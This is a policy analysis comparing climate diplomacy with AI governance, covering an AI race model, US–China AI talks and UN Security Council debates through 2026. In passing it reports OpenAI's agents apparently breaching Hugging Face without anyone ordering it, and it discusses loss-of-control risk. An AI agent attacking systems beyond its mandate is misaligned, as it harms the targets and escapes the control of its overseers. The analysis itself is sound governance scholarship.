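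Governments and developers have not agreed on any such danger point for AI. Companies set thresholds for their own models, such as Anthropic's CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, but these are judgements about when to add safeguards. Nobody knows what level of capability would make a loss of control likely. If the experiments are a guide, fear alone will not sustain an agreement on AI, however terrible a catastrophe governments expect. Research into where the danger begins would help cooperation more than more vivid warnings about the damage, but only if it greatly narrowed the uncertainty.

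Vague warnings may still have some value. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

The game is also difficult to apply to AI because a single developer could cross a danger point, however careful the others are. The climate threshold depends on what all the players do together, so one player's high contribution can offset another's low one.

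Students playing for a few euros also cannot show how states would behave. The players were anonymous, had equal stakes, and played for money only once, after some practice rounds. Governments deal with each other for decades, differ in wealth and exposure to harm, and answer to voters and industries. They can also reward or punish one another, which could make cooperation easier than it was in the laboratory. The samples were also small, and the difference between the known threshold and the narrowest range was not statistically significant. However, none of the thirty groups with wider ranges succeeded, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

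### The prize for moving first

The country that emits the most greenhouse gas wins no prize for doing so, whereas whoever first builds a far more capable AI system might gain a large economic and military advantage. Chatham House observes that people often reject calls to slow down because they see AI as a prize for the winner and an existential risk for the loser. Governments already act on similar reasoning. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes some countries treating AI as a resource for strategic competition, using measures such as export controls, and putting their own security ahead of global common goods.

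Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

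A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, these effects balance at

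s = μ / (e × n)

provided that μ is smaller than e × n. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

When μ = 1, two teams with maximum enmity have an s of 0.5 and a 50 percent risk of disaster. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how hostility and more competitors make cutting corners more attractive.

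This race involves no free riding. A team that causes a disaster suffers fully from it, but takes the risk anyway because it does not want a rival to win. If enmity is zero, the danger disappears, however many teams there are. In the climate example, by contrast, ten countries with no enmity toward each other still fail to cut emissions, because each gains by leaving the cuts to the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics and collective action problems as separate factors that make AI risks worse.

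A climate-style remedy could therefore leave part of the problem unsolved. Sharing the cost of safety research fairly would reduce free riding, but a government that wants to win would still have a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. An agreement to slow down together resembles mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. Barrett treats mutual restraint in a separate chapter.

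In the model, teams that know each other's skill take more risks than teams that know nothing, which complicates the usual advice to be more open. With two teams at maximum enmity, that knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, since a leader with a close rival has to give up safety to stay ahead. But this result concerns knowledge of capabilities, while checking compliance with an agreement would reveal a rival's precautions, and the model does not cover what happens when teams can see those.

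The model also assumes a single race with one winner. In practice, developers release one AI system after another, and a lead may last only a few months. If the prize is smaller or shorter-lived than in the model, developers have less reason to neglect safety. Some precautions may help a company compete, because customers want reliable products. The model also leaves out governments, which could regulate the teams. If all governments enforced the same minimum level of safety, a developer could no longer get ahead by going below it.

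### Speed, number of actors and who bears the harm

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) calls the climate crisis a stark warning for AI, because governments find it hard to act even on a slow-moving problem. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so the Kyoto process took roughly twenty to thirty times as long as that lag.

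Smaller groups can move faster. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, whereas the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, is an environmental precedent for quick action. But Chesterman thinks major changes to global institutions require a crisis, and waiting for one is a poor plan if the first serious AI accident could be irreversible.

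The small number of leading AI powers also makes an agreement easier to enforce. Two countries can hold each other to a bargain by threatening to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Barrett's chapter explains that this threat loses force in larger groups. It is not credible when one of many members leaves, because the others would hurt themselves by abandoning their own efforts. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, for example, other countries went ahead with it. Since the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, an agreement on frontier development could rest largely on this kind of mutual threat.

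Having few important players does not guarantee an agreement. Cihon and colleagues warn that progress on rules for a new technology is hard when a few states have much larger stakes in it than others, or when companies know much more than governments. Both conditions apply to AI. According to Chesterman, a few private companies make many of the crucial decisions about what to build and when to release it. Governments can regulate these companies, but first they need to understand what the companies are doing. More actors are involved in the spread of existing capabilities, and their number will probably grow as capable models become cheaper to build.

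Anomaly notes that the countries with the most poor people tend to have contributed least to climate change, which is one reason they may see costly emission limits as unfair. Countries without frontier developers are in a similar position on AI, since they can suffer from a model with no say in its release. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that calls for shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the developers and states that have the most power over AI.

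Leading countries are more exposed to their own AI than the climate comparison suggests. Criminals can turn an American or Chinese model against people in the country that produced it, and a loss of control could begin inside the developer's own systems. The richest countries also have many valuable targets for hackers. These risks give them a reason to pay for safeguards elsewhere, as industrial countries did when they compensated developing countries for the cost of protecting the ozone layer. Those payments served the industrial countries' own interests because they expected to benefit more from the agreement.

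Self-interest alone leads countries to take some action on both problems. The first cuts in emissions cost very little, so a country may make them for its own benefit, and a country that fixes flaws in its own software gets much of the protection itself. A government may also stop its developers from publishing models that criminals could use against its citizens, as long as it does not expect an equivalent model to appear elsewhere. Self-interest is least reliable in frontier AI development, where a government that holds back may let a rival take the lead.

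## US–China talks on AI and their precedent in climate diplomacy

The United States and China have discussed the risks of AI since 2024, but neither has agreed to limit what its own developers build. Their leaders have announced more than they have put in writing, and officials have carried out less than what was written. Press reports often fail to distinguish between what was announced, written down and carried out, so the table lists each separately.

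| Meeting | Announced | Written down | Done by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Government talks on AI risks | Separate accounts, no joint statement | One session |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in both governments' accounts | No known follow-up |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | China confirmed a dialogue, not a protocol | No published protocol |
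| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Yes, in a White House fact sheet | AI talks in New York just before the summit |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" | No | Nothing known |

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. The US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Zheng, in the collection of American and Chinese essays discussed earlier, also blames differing views of the threat and the political transition in the US.

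In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was a declaration, not a formal agreement. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The wording also leaves both countries free to use AI in systems that warn of an attack or advise the person who decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and to bring in Britain, France and Russia, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

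Donald Trump and Xi called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but formal talks on AI risks did not resume until 2026. On 14 May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview during a summit in Beijing that the two delegations were discussing AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

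Bessent was describing a plan, though some websites have since called it a signed pact. China confirmed only part of it. On 19 May its foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, without giving its scope or mentioning non-state actors.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning them for September and had not yet settled the dates, participants and agenda. China wanted the talks to be technical rather than political this time.

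### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade talks. The teams also "held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The body of the article has one sentence on the subject.

Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing's statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's commitment to hold the "next exchange" by November, which suggests the White House counted the New York talks as the first.

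Non-state actors remained a concern. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab 48, 2026). But the White House did not say which agencies would run the channel or what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what the two sides would tell each other. The breach of Hugging Face in July shows why these details matter. OpenAI's agents caused it, so the American government could warn China about a similar incident only if the company told the government first.

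Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

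Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying in one sentence that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first limit would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

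No written statement released after the meeting contained this agreement, according to VOA. Xi's published remarks were more general. He called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The same day, the two leaders and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration that included a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks.

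Even a clear rule might not give humans much control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then approve each attack without really judging it.

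On 20 November, Trump went further than Bessent and announced that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), this was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race, but he gave no details of the guardrails' contents or timing.

Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. Officials discussed AI alongside trade in New York, and the White House may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange it had promised by November. But that conversation also covered trade and Taiwan, and was not the technical exchange China had asked for. There is no public sign that experts from the two governments have compared testing methods or that anyone has used the incident channel.

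### Why the governments started with non-state actors

Neither government gains if criminals shut down a bank or terrorists make a pathogen. Preventing such acts also does not seem to require limiting either country's own AI programme. Zheng considers this an easier subject for talks than military or economic affairs because it mainly concerns technical safeguards, not the balance of power. Chan notes that the two countries have already cooperated to a limited degree against terrorism, cybercrime and drug trafficking.

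The subject becomes much harder when it includes open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, because keeping their hacking abilities from criminals could mean asking Chinese developers to stop publishing their best models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see this as a disguised attempt to make its AI industry less competitive. They add that the United States does not restrict its own open models, and that the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan encouraged them.

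They propose that the two countries work together to make open models safer, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem. This would avoid a dispute over whether to publish such models, but attackers could keep downloading dangerous ones until the research succeeded. The governments can therefore agree to keep powerful models from non-state actors while leaving open one of the easiest ways to get them.

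Non-state attackers are also hard to separate from states. A government may be willing to report an independent criminal to its rival, but it is unlikely to report hackers who work for it, like the Chinese group that Anthropic described as state-sponsored in 2025.

### What the American and Chinese essayists proposed

The Brookings Institution, an American research institute, and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Participants wrote essays before the government talks resumed, and Chan's three proposals can be used to judge what the governments have done since.

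Chan's first proposal is common safeguards, under which developers in both countries would block the same kinds of help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is weaker because two governments can test models in the same way and still allow them to answer different requests.

Chan also wants the governments to share information on people who try to misuse AI, including their methods, likely aims and possible identities. This could reveal an operation spread across several countries that no government would recognise on its own. The two governments have announced nothing similar, perhaps because sharing this information would require the most trust.

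The incident channel resembles Chan's third proposal, for emergency communication. He imagines an attacker who makes an attack on one country look as if it came from another. If a group in a third country made an attack on an American power company appear Chinese, Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility and offer evidence before Washington retaliated. A denial alone would not be very convincing, since a guilty government would deny it too. Officials therefore need some experience of each other before a crisis, which makes Chan's suggestion that they also use the channel for regular exchanges in quiet times important.

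O'Hanlon doubts that these measures are enough and points out that governments have struggled to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. His other ideas include screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA.

Qi thinks cooperation is feasible if the two countries work on specific dangers without first settling their political differences, proceed in small steps that can build trust, and avoid holding back economic development. The governments have roughly met the first two conditions. The third is more difficult because American export controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese officials can hardly treat AI safety as separate from development while those controls remain.

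Zheng considers an agreement between two countries only a start, since attackers could turn to a third. He wants China and the United States to agree on red lines and then promote them in regional and global forums, eventually creating AI rules similar to those against nuclear proliferation. The limits of a two-country agreement will matter more as other countries become able to build dangerous models. For now, the two governments could reduce the risk considerably on their own, since most leading developers are American or Chinese.

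American analysts disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant, proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both views, considered even Triolo's plan too ambitious for the next phase and preferred regular exchanges between technical experts, without bargaining. Two months later the governments announced a channel for incidents, which is part of what Triolo wanted, but no public red lines.

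### Does the American lead make talks possible?

Bessent said in May he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead. He also said the United States would build its best practices and values into the safeguards and then "roll those out to the world". On this view, slowing American development would remove China's reason to negotiate. In November he said American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

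The case of Mythos gives this claim some support. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to repair their systems, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks may have flaws that only a foreign model can find, which gives China's government a good reason to talk to the United States, the country that controls the model.

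But the United States also led in AI during the two years without talks, so its lead is not enough to produce them. Chinese interest also predated Mythos. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the government dialogue in January, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. China has not yet had a position of strength, so nobody can test whether it would negotiate from one.

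Chinese scholars interpret the American position more critically. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that if each country seeks safety through superiority, both may become less secure. She says China would not accept a passive role under rules set by the United States alone, an arrangement close to what Bessent described. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to treat civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange as threats, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

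The talks can continue despite this disagreement because they require little of either side. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks prolonging the talks is itself China's aim. If he is right, another round of talks is poor evidence of progress on safety.

### What happened to climate cooperation

Just before the May summit, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge that China and the United States share. Their climate diplomacy shows that they can reach useful agreements but can also abandon them quickly.

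In Beijing in November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets together. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to get about 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. The two countries produced roughly two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, so their announcement made it harder for other countries to justify waiting. It helped lead to the Paris Agreement a year later.

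The United States and China each chose their own climate target and did not make it conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a similar approach for AI, with "parallel" action and no trading of concessions. But the climate targets had numbers and dates, and outsiders could check them against energy and emissions statistics. The AI talks have produced nothing that they could check this way.

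At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, the United States and China promised to set up a working group on cutting emissions during the 2020s. It had not begun regular work when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August 2022 China suspended the climate talks in response. The visit had nothing to do with the climate, but stopping the talks was an easy way to protest because a few months' delay would cause China no immediate harm.

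The same announcement is a warning for cooperation on non-state actors. China also suspended cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, criminal investigations and the return of illegal migrants. It did so even though drug trafficking and organised crime harm both countries, just as terrorists with powerful AI would.

China also cancelled three sets of military talks that August, including meetings on preventing accidents at sea, while tension around Taiwan was high and the danger of a misunderstanding was greater than usual. An AI incident channel might therefore be no safer from suspension, even though closing it in a crisis could hurt both countries within hours.

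In November 2022, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks, and the American climate envoy, John Kerry, travelled to Beijing the following July. In November 2023, two years after Glasgow, the governments agreed to put the working group into operation. Biden and Xi met in California the next day and agreed to restore military contacts and hold the government talks on AI that later took place in Geneva. The AI talks therefore began as part of the same improvement in relations, and there was little reason to expect them to continue once that improvement ended.

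The United States has since withdrawn from much of the climate regime. In January 2025 Trump ordered it to leave the Paris Agreement for the second time, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered it to leave the UN climate convention and the IPCC. These decisions followed a change of government and were not caused by a dispute with China. A change of government may threaten long-term cooperation more than a diplomatic dispute does, because the new government may reject the whole purpose of an agreement.

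Some benefits of climate cooperation can outlast the talks. China kept building wind and solar power after talks stopped in August 2022, for its own economic reasons. AI developers may likewise keep their safeguards when diplomats stop meeting. But a channel for communicating about AI incidents is useless unless the other side answers, so domestic measures cannot replace it.

### What could break the AI talks

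The AI talks have already survived one serious dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced chips, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China objected but went ahead with the meeting. This is modest evidence that the two governments can discuss AI risks while competing over AI, although the meeting required no concessions from either.

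Taiwan would be a harder test. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that relations could suffer if the United States did not "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. The events of 2022 explain why O'Hanlon's essay on AI misuse also appeals for a settlement between China and Taiwan.

The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump assured Xi their countries would stay out of trouble while both men were in charge. The record of US–China climate diplomacy gives little reason to think such an understanding would outlast either leader unless officials had made it part of their routine work.

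Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). Trade will be urgent because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two governments have already quarrelled over an American warning to companies about new Chinese regulations. Neither government has promised an AI agreement in Miami. Trump's "joint guardrails" still need a text that both governments publish, and the incident channel needs named agencies and a list of events those agencies must report.

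## Climate change and AI before the UN Security Council

While the United States and China negotiate, other governments have asked the UN Security Council to treat AI as a threat to peace. The Council has fifteen members, and five of them (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can each veto a resolution. If the Council finds a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can impose duties on every country. Governments worried about climate change first took the issue to the Council in 2007, sixteen years before it met on AI.

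### How a problem becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this kind of attempt in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually a leader or official, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people want to protect, such as a state. The speaker asks an audience to accept measures that normal political rules would not allow. Securitization succeeds only if the audience agrees that the threat is real and urgent.

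For Buzan and his colleagues, a problem is securitized once the audience accepts the threat to the point where a leader could justify exceptional measures, even if no one takes them. A government can therefore securitize a problem and still do nothing about it. The three scholars mostly regarded securitization as a failure of ordinary politics, because people who fear for their survival are less willing to debate and more willing to accept secrecy.

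Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for threats on a larger scale than the state, such as those each side saw in the Cold War. In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears applied it to dangers to humanity as a whole. He argues that states so often fail to take exceptional measures against dangers that could kill everyone because success depends on agreement among the great powers, which their rivalry tends to prevent. Each power sees the danger as a rival's threat to its own nation and tries to protect itself by getting ahead. After 1945, American and Soviet leaders both knew what atomic bombs could do, but they could not agree on international control and built more of them.

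### Climate change at the Council

Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007, and more than fifty delegations spoke. The British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, argued that an unstable climate would worsen causes of conflict such as migration and competition for resources. Papua New Guinea, speaking for Pacific island states, said the danger to them was no less serious than the danger to countries facing guns and bombs.

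Pakistan spoke for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and accused the Council of encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. China said the Council lacked the expertise to deal with climate change and was the wrong place for decisions that needed wide participation. The Council adopted no resolution or statement.

This objection was about power as well as expertise. All parties to the UN climate convention negotiate its rules, and rich countries have accepted that they should lead in cutting emissions and help poorer ones pay. In the Council, a few countries decide, and the permanent members include some of the largest emitters. Moving the debate there could shift it from what rich countries owe to the dangers that poor, unstable countries pose.

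However, developing countries did not all agree. Pacific island states wanted the Council involved because they doubted that the climate talks would save them in time.

In July 2011, under Germany's presidency, the Council expressed concern that climate change might in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace. It did so in a presidential statement, which needs the consent of all members but does not bind countries as a resolution can. In 2017 the Council went further in a resolution on the Lake Chad Basin, recognising climate and ecological changes as among the causes of instability there. The UN mission in Somalia gained an adviser on climate and security in 2020.

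Ireland and Niger tried to make this approach general. Their draft resolution asked the UN to include climate-related security risks in its work on preventing conflict, and asked the secretary-general for a report within two years. It would not have required any country to cut its emissions. More than 110 countries sponsored the draft, but Russia vetoed it on 13 December 2021. Twelve Council members voted in favour, India also voted against, and China abstained.

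Supporters argued that drought and the loss of farmland were already contributing to conflict in places such as the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, and that peacekeepers needed to plan for this. Russia replied that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one, distract from other causes of conflict and give the Council a pretext to intervene almost anywhere. India wanted to keep the subject in the UN climate talks, where developing countries have a say, and complained that rich countries had not delivered the money they had promised. China shared much of this criticism.

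The Council could not agree on even this modest text. Its members had accepted a link between climate and conflict in particular places, where they could examine the evidence and limit the consequences. A general link would have applied to every future crisis, which made it riskier for countries that distrusted the Council.

### The first three meetings on AI

Britain was also the first to bring AI to the Council, on 18 July 2023. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse" and that the American delegate cautioned against its use for censorship or repression. The South China Morning Post reported that China also wanted the Council to look for ways to use AI to resolve conflicts. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI and preferred to leave it to specialised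 forums. China had made a similar argument about climate change in 2007.

The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken as chair. He said AI could help hackers make attacks more destructive and harder to trace (VOA, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI, and opposed discriminatory barriers (Zhang 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*).

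South Korea then made a debate on AI the main event of its Council presidency, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired it on 24 September 2025. Yoshua Bengio briefed the members by video, and again in person a year later. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to govern AI as it had once responded to nuclear weapons. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked more narrowly that the Council promote human oversight of military AI.

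African speakers also worried about being left behind. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations they needed. These governments thought the Council would miss much of the problem if it dealt only with dangerous models.

By then the American position had changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to the Lexington Institute's favorable account of his speech, *Kratsios On AI*. China said the world urgently needed consensus on AI governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025).

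Three months later, on 31 December, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement, which was not a Council decision. It recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and promised to follow what AI meant for it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the four avoided taking a position on AI governance because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it.

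| Date | Subject | Convened or proposed by | Adopted by the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Climate | Britain | Nothing |
| July 2011 | Climate | Germany | Presidential statement |
| December 2021 | Climate | Ireland and Niger | Nothing (Russian veto) |
| July 2023 | AI | Britain | Nothing |
| December 2024 | AI | United States | Nothing |
| September 2025 | AI | South Korea | Nothing |
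| September 2026 | AI | France | No known text |

The Council has adopted related texts, such as a general presidential statement on scientific developments and peace in October 2024. In September 2026 it was due to issue its first statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the talks were tense, partly because members disagreed about new language on technology. Governments can struggle to agree on wording even when they share an interest, as they do in keeping AI from terrorists.

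### What the speakers asked for in September 2026

France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026 on the safety of frontier AI, including loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that the subject falls within the Council's remit because AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, a European diplomat gave a different reason, asking whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war.

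All four outside speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their requests:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of serious incidents.
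- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new threats.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full agent traces, the records of each step an AI agent takes. He also called for wider use of open-source AI.
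- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for frontier developers to need a licence, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports.

Amodei used the strongest security language. He called AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, and said that managing it badly would put all of humanity at risk. This is an attempt at macrosecuritization. Yet he and the others mostly proposed ordinary regulation and diplomacy, which national governments or other UN bodies could handle, and nobody asked the Council to impose sanctions.

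According to dpa-AFX (2026), Delangue blamed science-fiction imagery and humanlike descriptions of AI for frightening the public, and said that "fear-based narratives" were a poor basis for decisions. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. If he is right, strict controls on access could make the world less safe, though his company has an interest in this conclusion.

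Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons looks like the easiest proposal to adopt, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. For the same reason, a ban alone would add little. Terrorists would ignore it, so it would also have to require governments to regulate the models, for instance by making developers test them and block dangerous requests. The Council has imposed similar duties before, in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI, so his government might accept a narrow agreement even though it rejects broader ones.

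### How the United States and China answered

Kratsios told the September 2026 meeting that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development or create new global structures. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). The Indian Express reported that he wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise.

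Fu supported more international cooperation, including on emergency response, and wanted the law to regulate technology companies. But he accused "certain major Powers", apparently the United States, of seeking digital hegemony through monopoly. He said forcing countries to choose between rival technologies would split technical standards and endanger global security. His remedies included open-source AI and China's own initiative for global governance.

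Both answers fit Sears's account. Kratsios said his government's primary responsibility was to ensure that AI benefited American citizens and protected their liberty. Fu spoke of AI as an asset for all humanity, but much of his criticism concerned American dominance. The two governments could agree that AI might be dangerous and still disagree about whom the Council should protect and from what.

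Climate change divided the permanent members differently than AI has. In 2021 Russia blocked a climate draft that the United States supported, whereas the United States is the most outspoken opponent of global rules on AI. No country has put a draft resolution on AI to a vote, so China has never had to choose between its support for UN governance and its suspicion of the Council's powers. Its position is therefore less clear than its speeches suggest. The United States has also not had to decide whether it would veto a text limited to biological weapons.

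AI also poses a legal problem for the Council that armies do not. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* observes that governments designed the Council to respond to conduct it can attribute to identifiable actors. In the July breach of Hugging Face, apparently nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to attack. It is not obvious whether the threat to peace in such a case would be the agents, the company or the government that failed to regulate it, and the Council has done little to work out how Article 39 applies. Climate change raises a similar problem because nobody can attribute a drought to one country's emissions alone.

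### Does a security label persuade the public?

Diplomats in the Council represent governments, many of which depend on voters. Experiments on how people react to different descriptions of a danger can therefore test part of the case for security language, but only its effect on domestic audiences.

In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), Myers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 Americans in December 2010. They had sorted the respondents into six groups by attitude to climate change, from "alarmed" to "dismissive". Each person read one of three randomly assigned news articles, which presented climate change as a risk to the environment, public health or national security and described the benefits of acting. The researchers then asked readers about their emotions, including hope and anger.

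Across the groups, the health article was the most likely to produce emotions consistent with support for action. The security article appeared to backfire among doubtful or dismissive readers, making some of them angry. These are the people that advocates of a security frame most hope to win over, on the theory that sceptics trust generals more than environmentalists.

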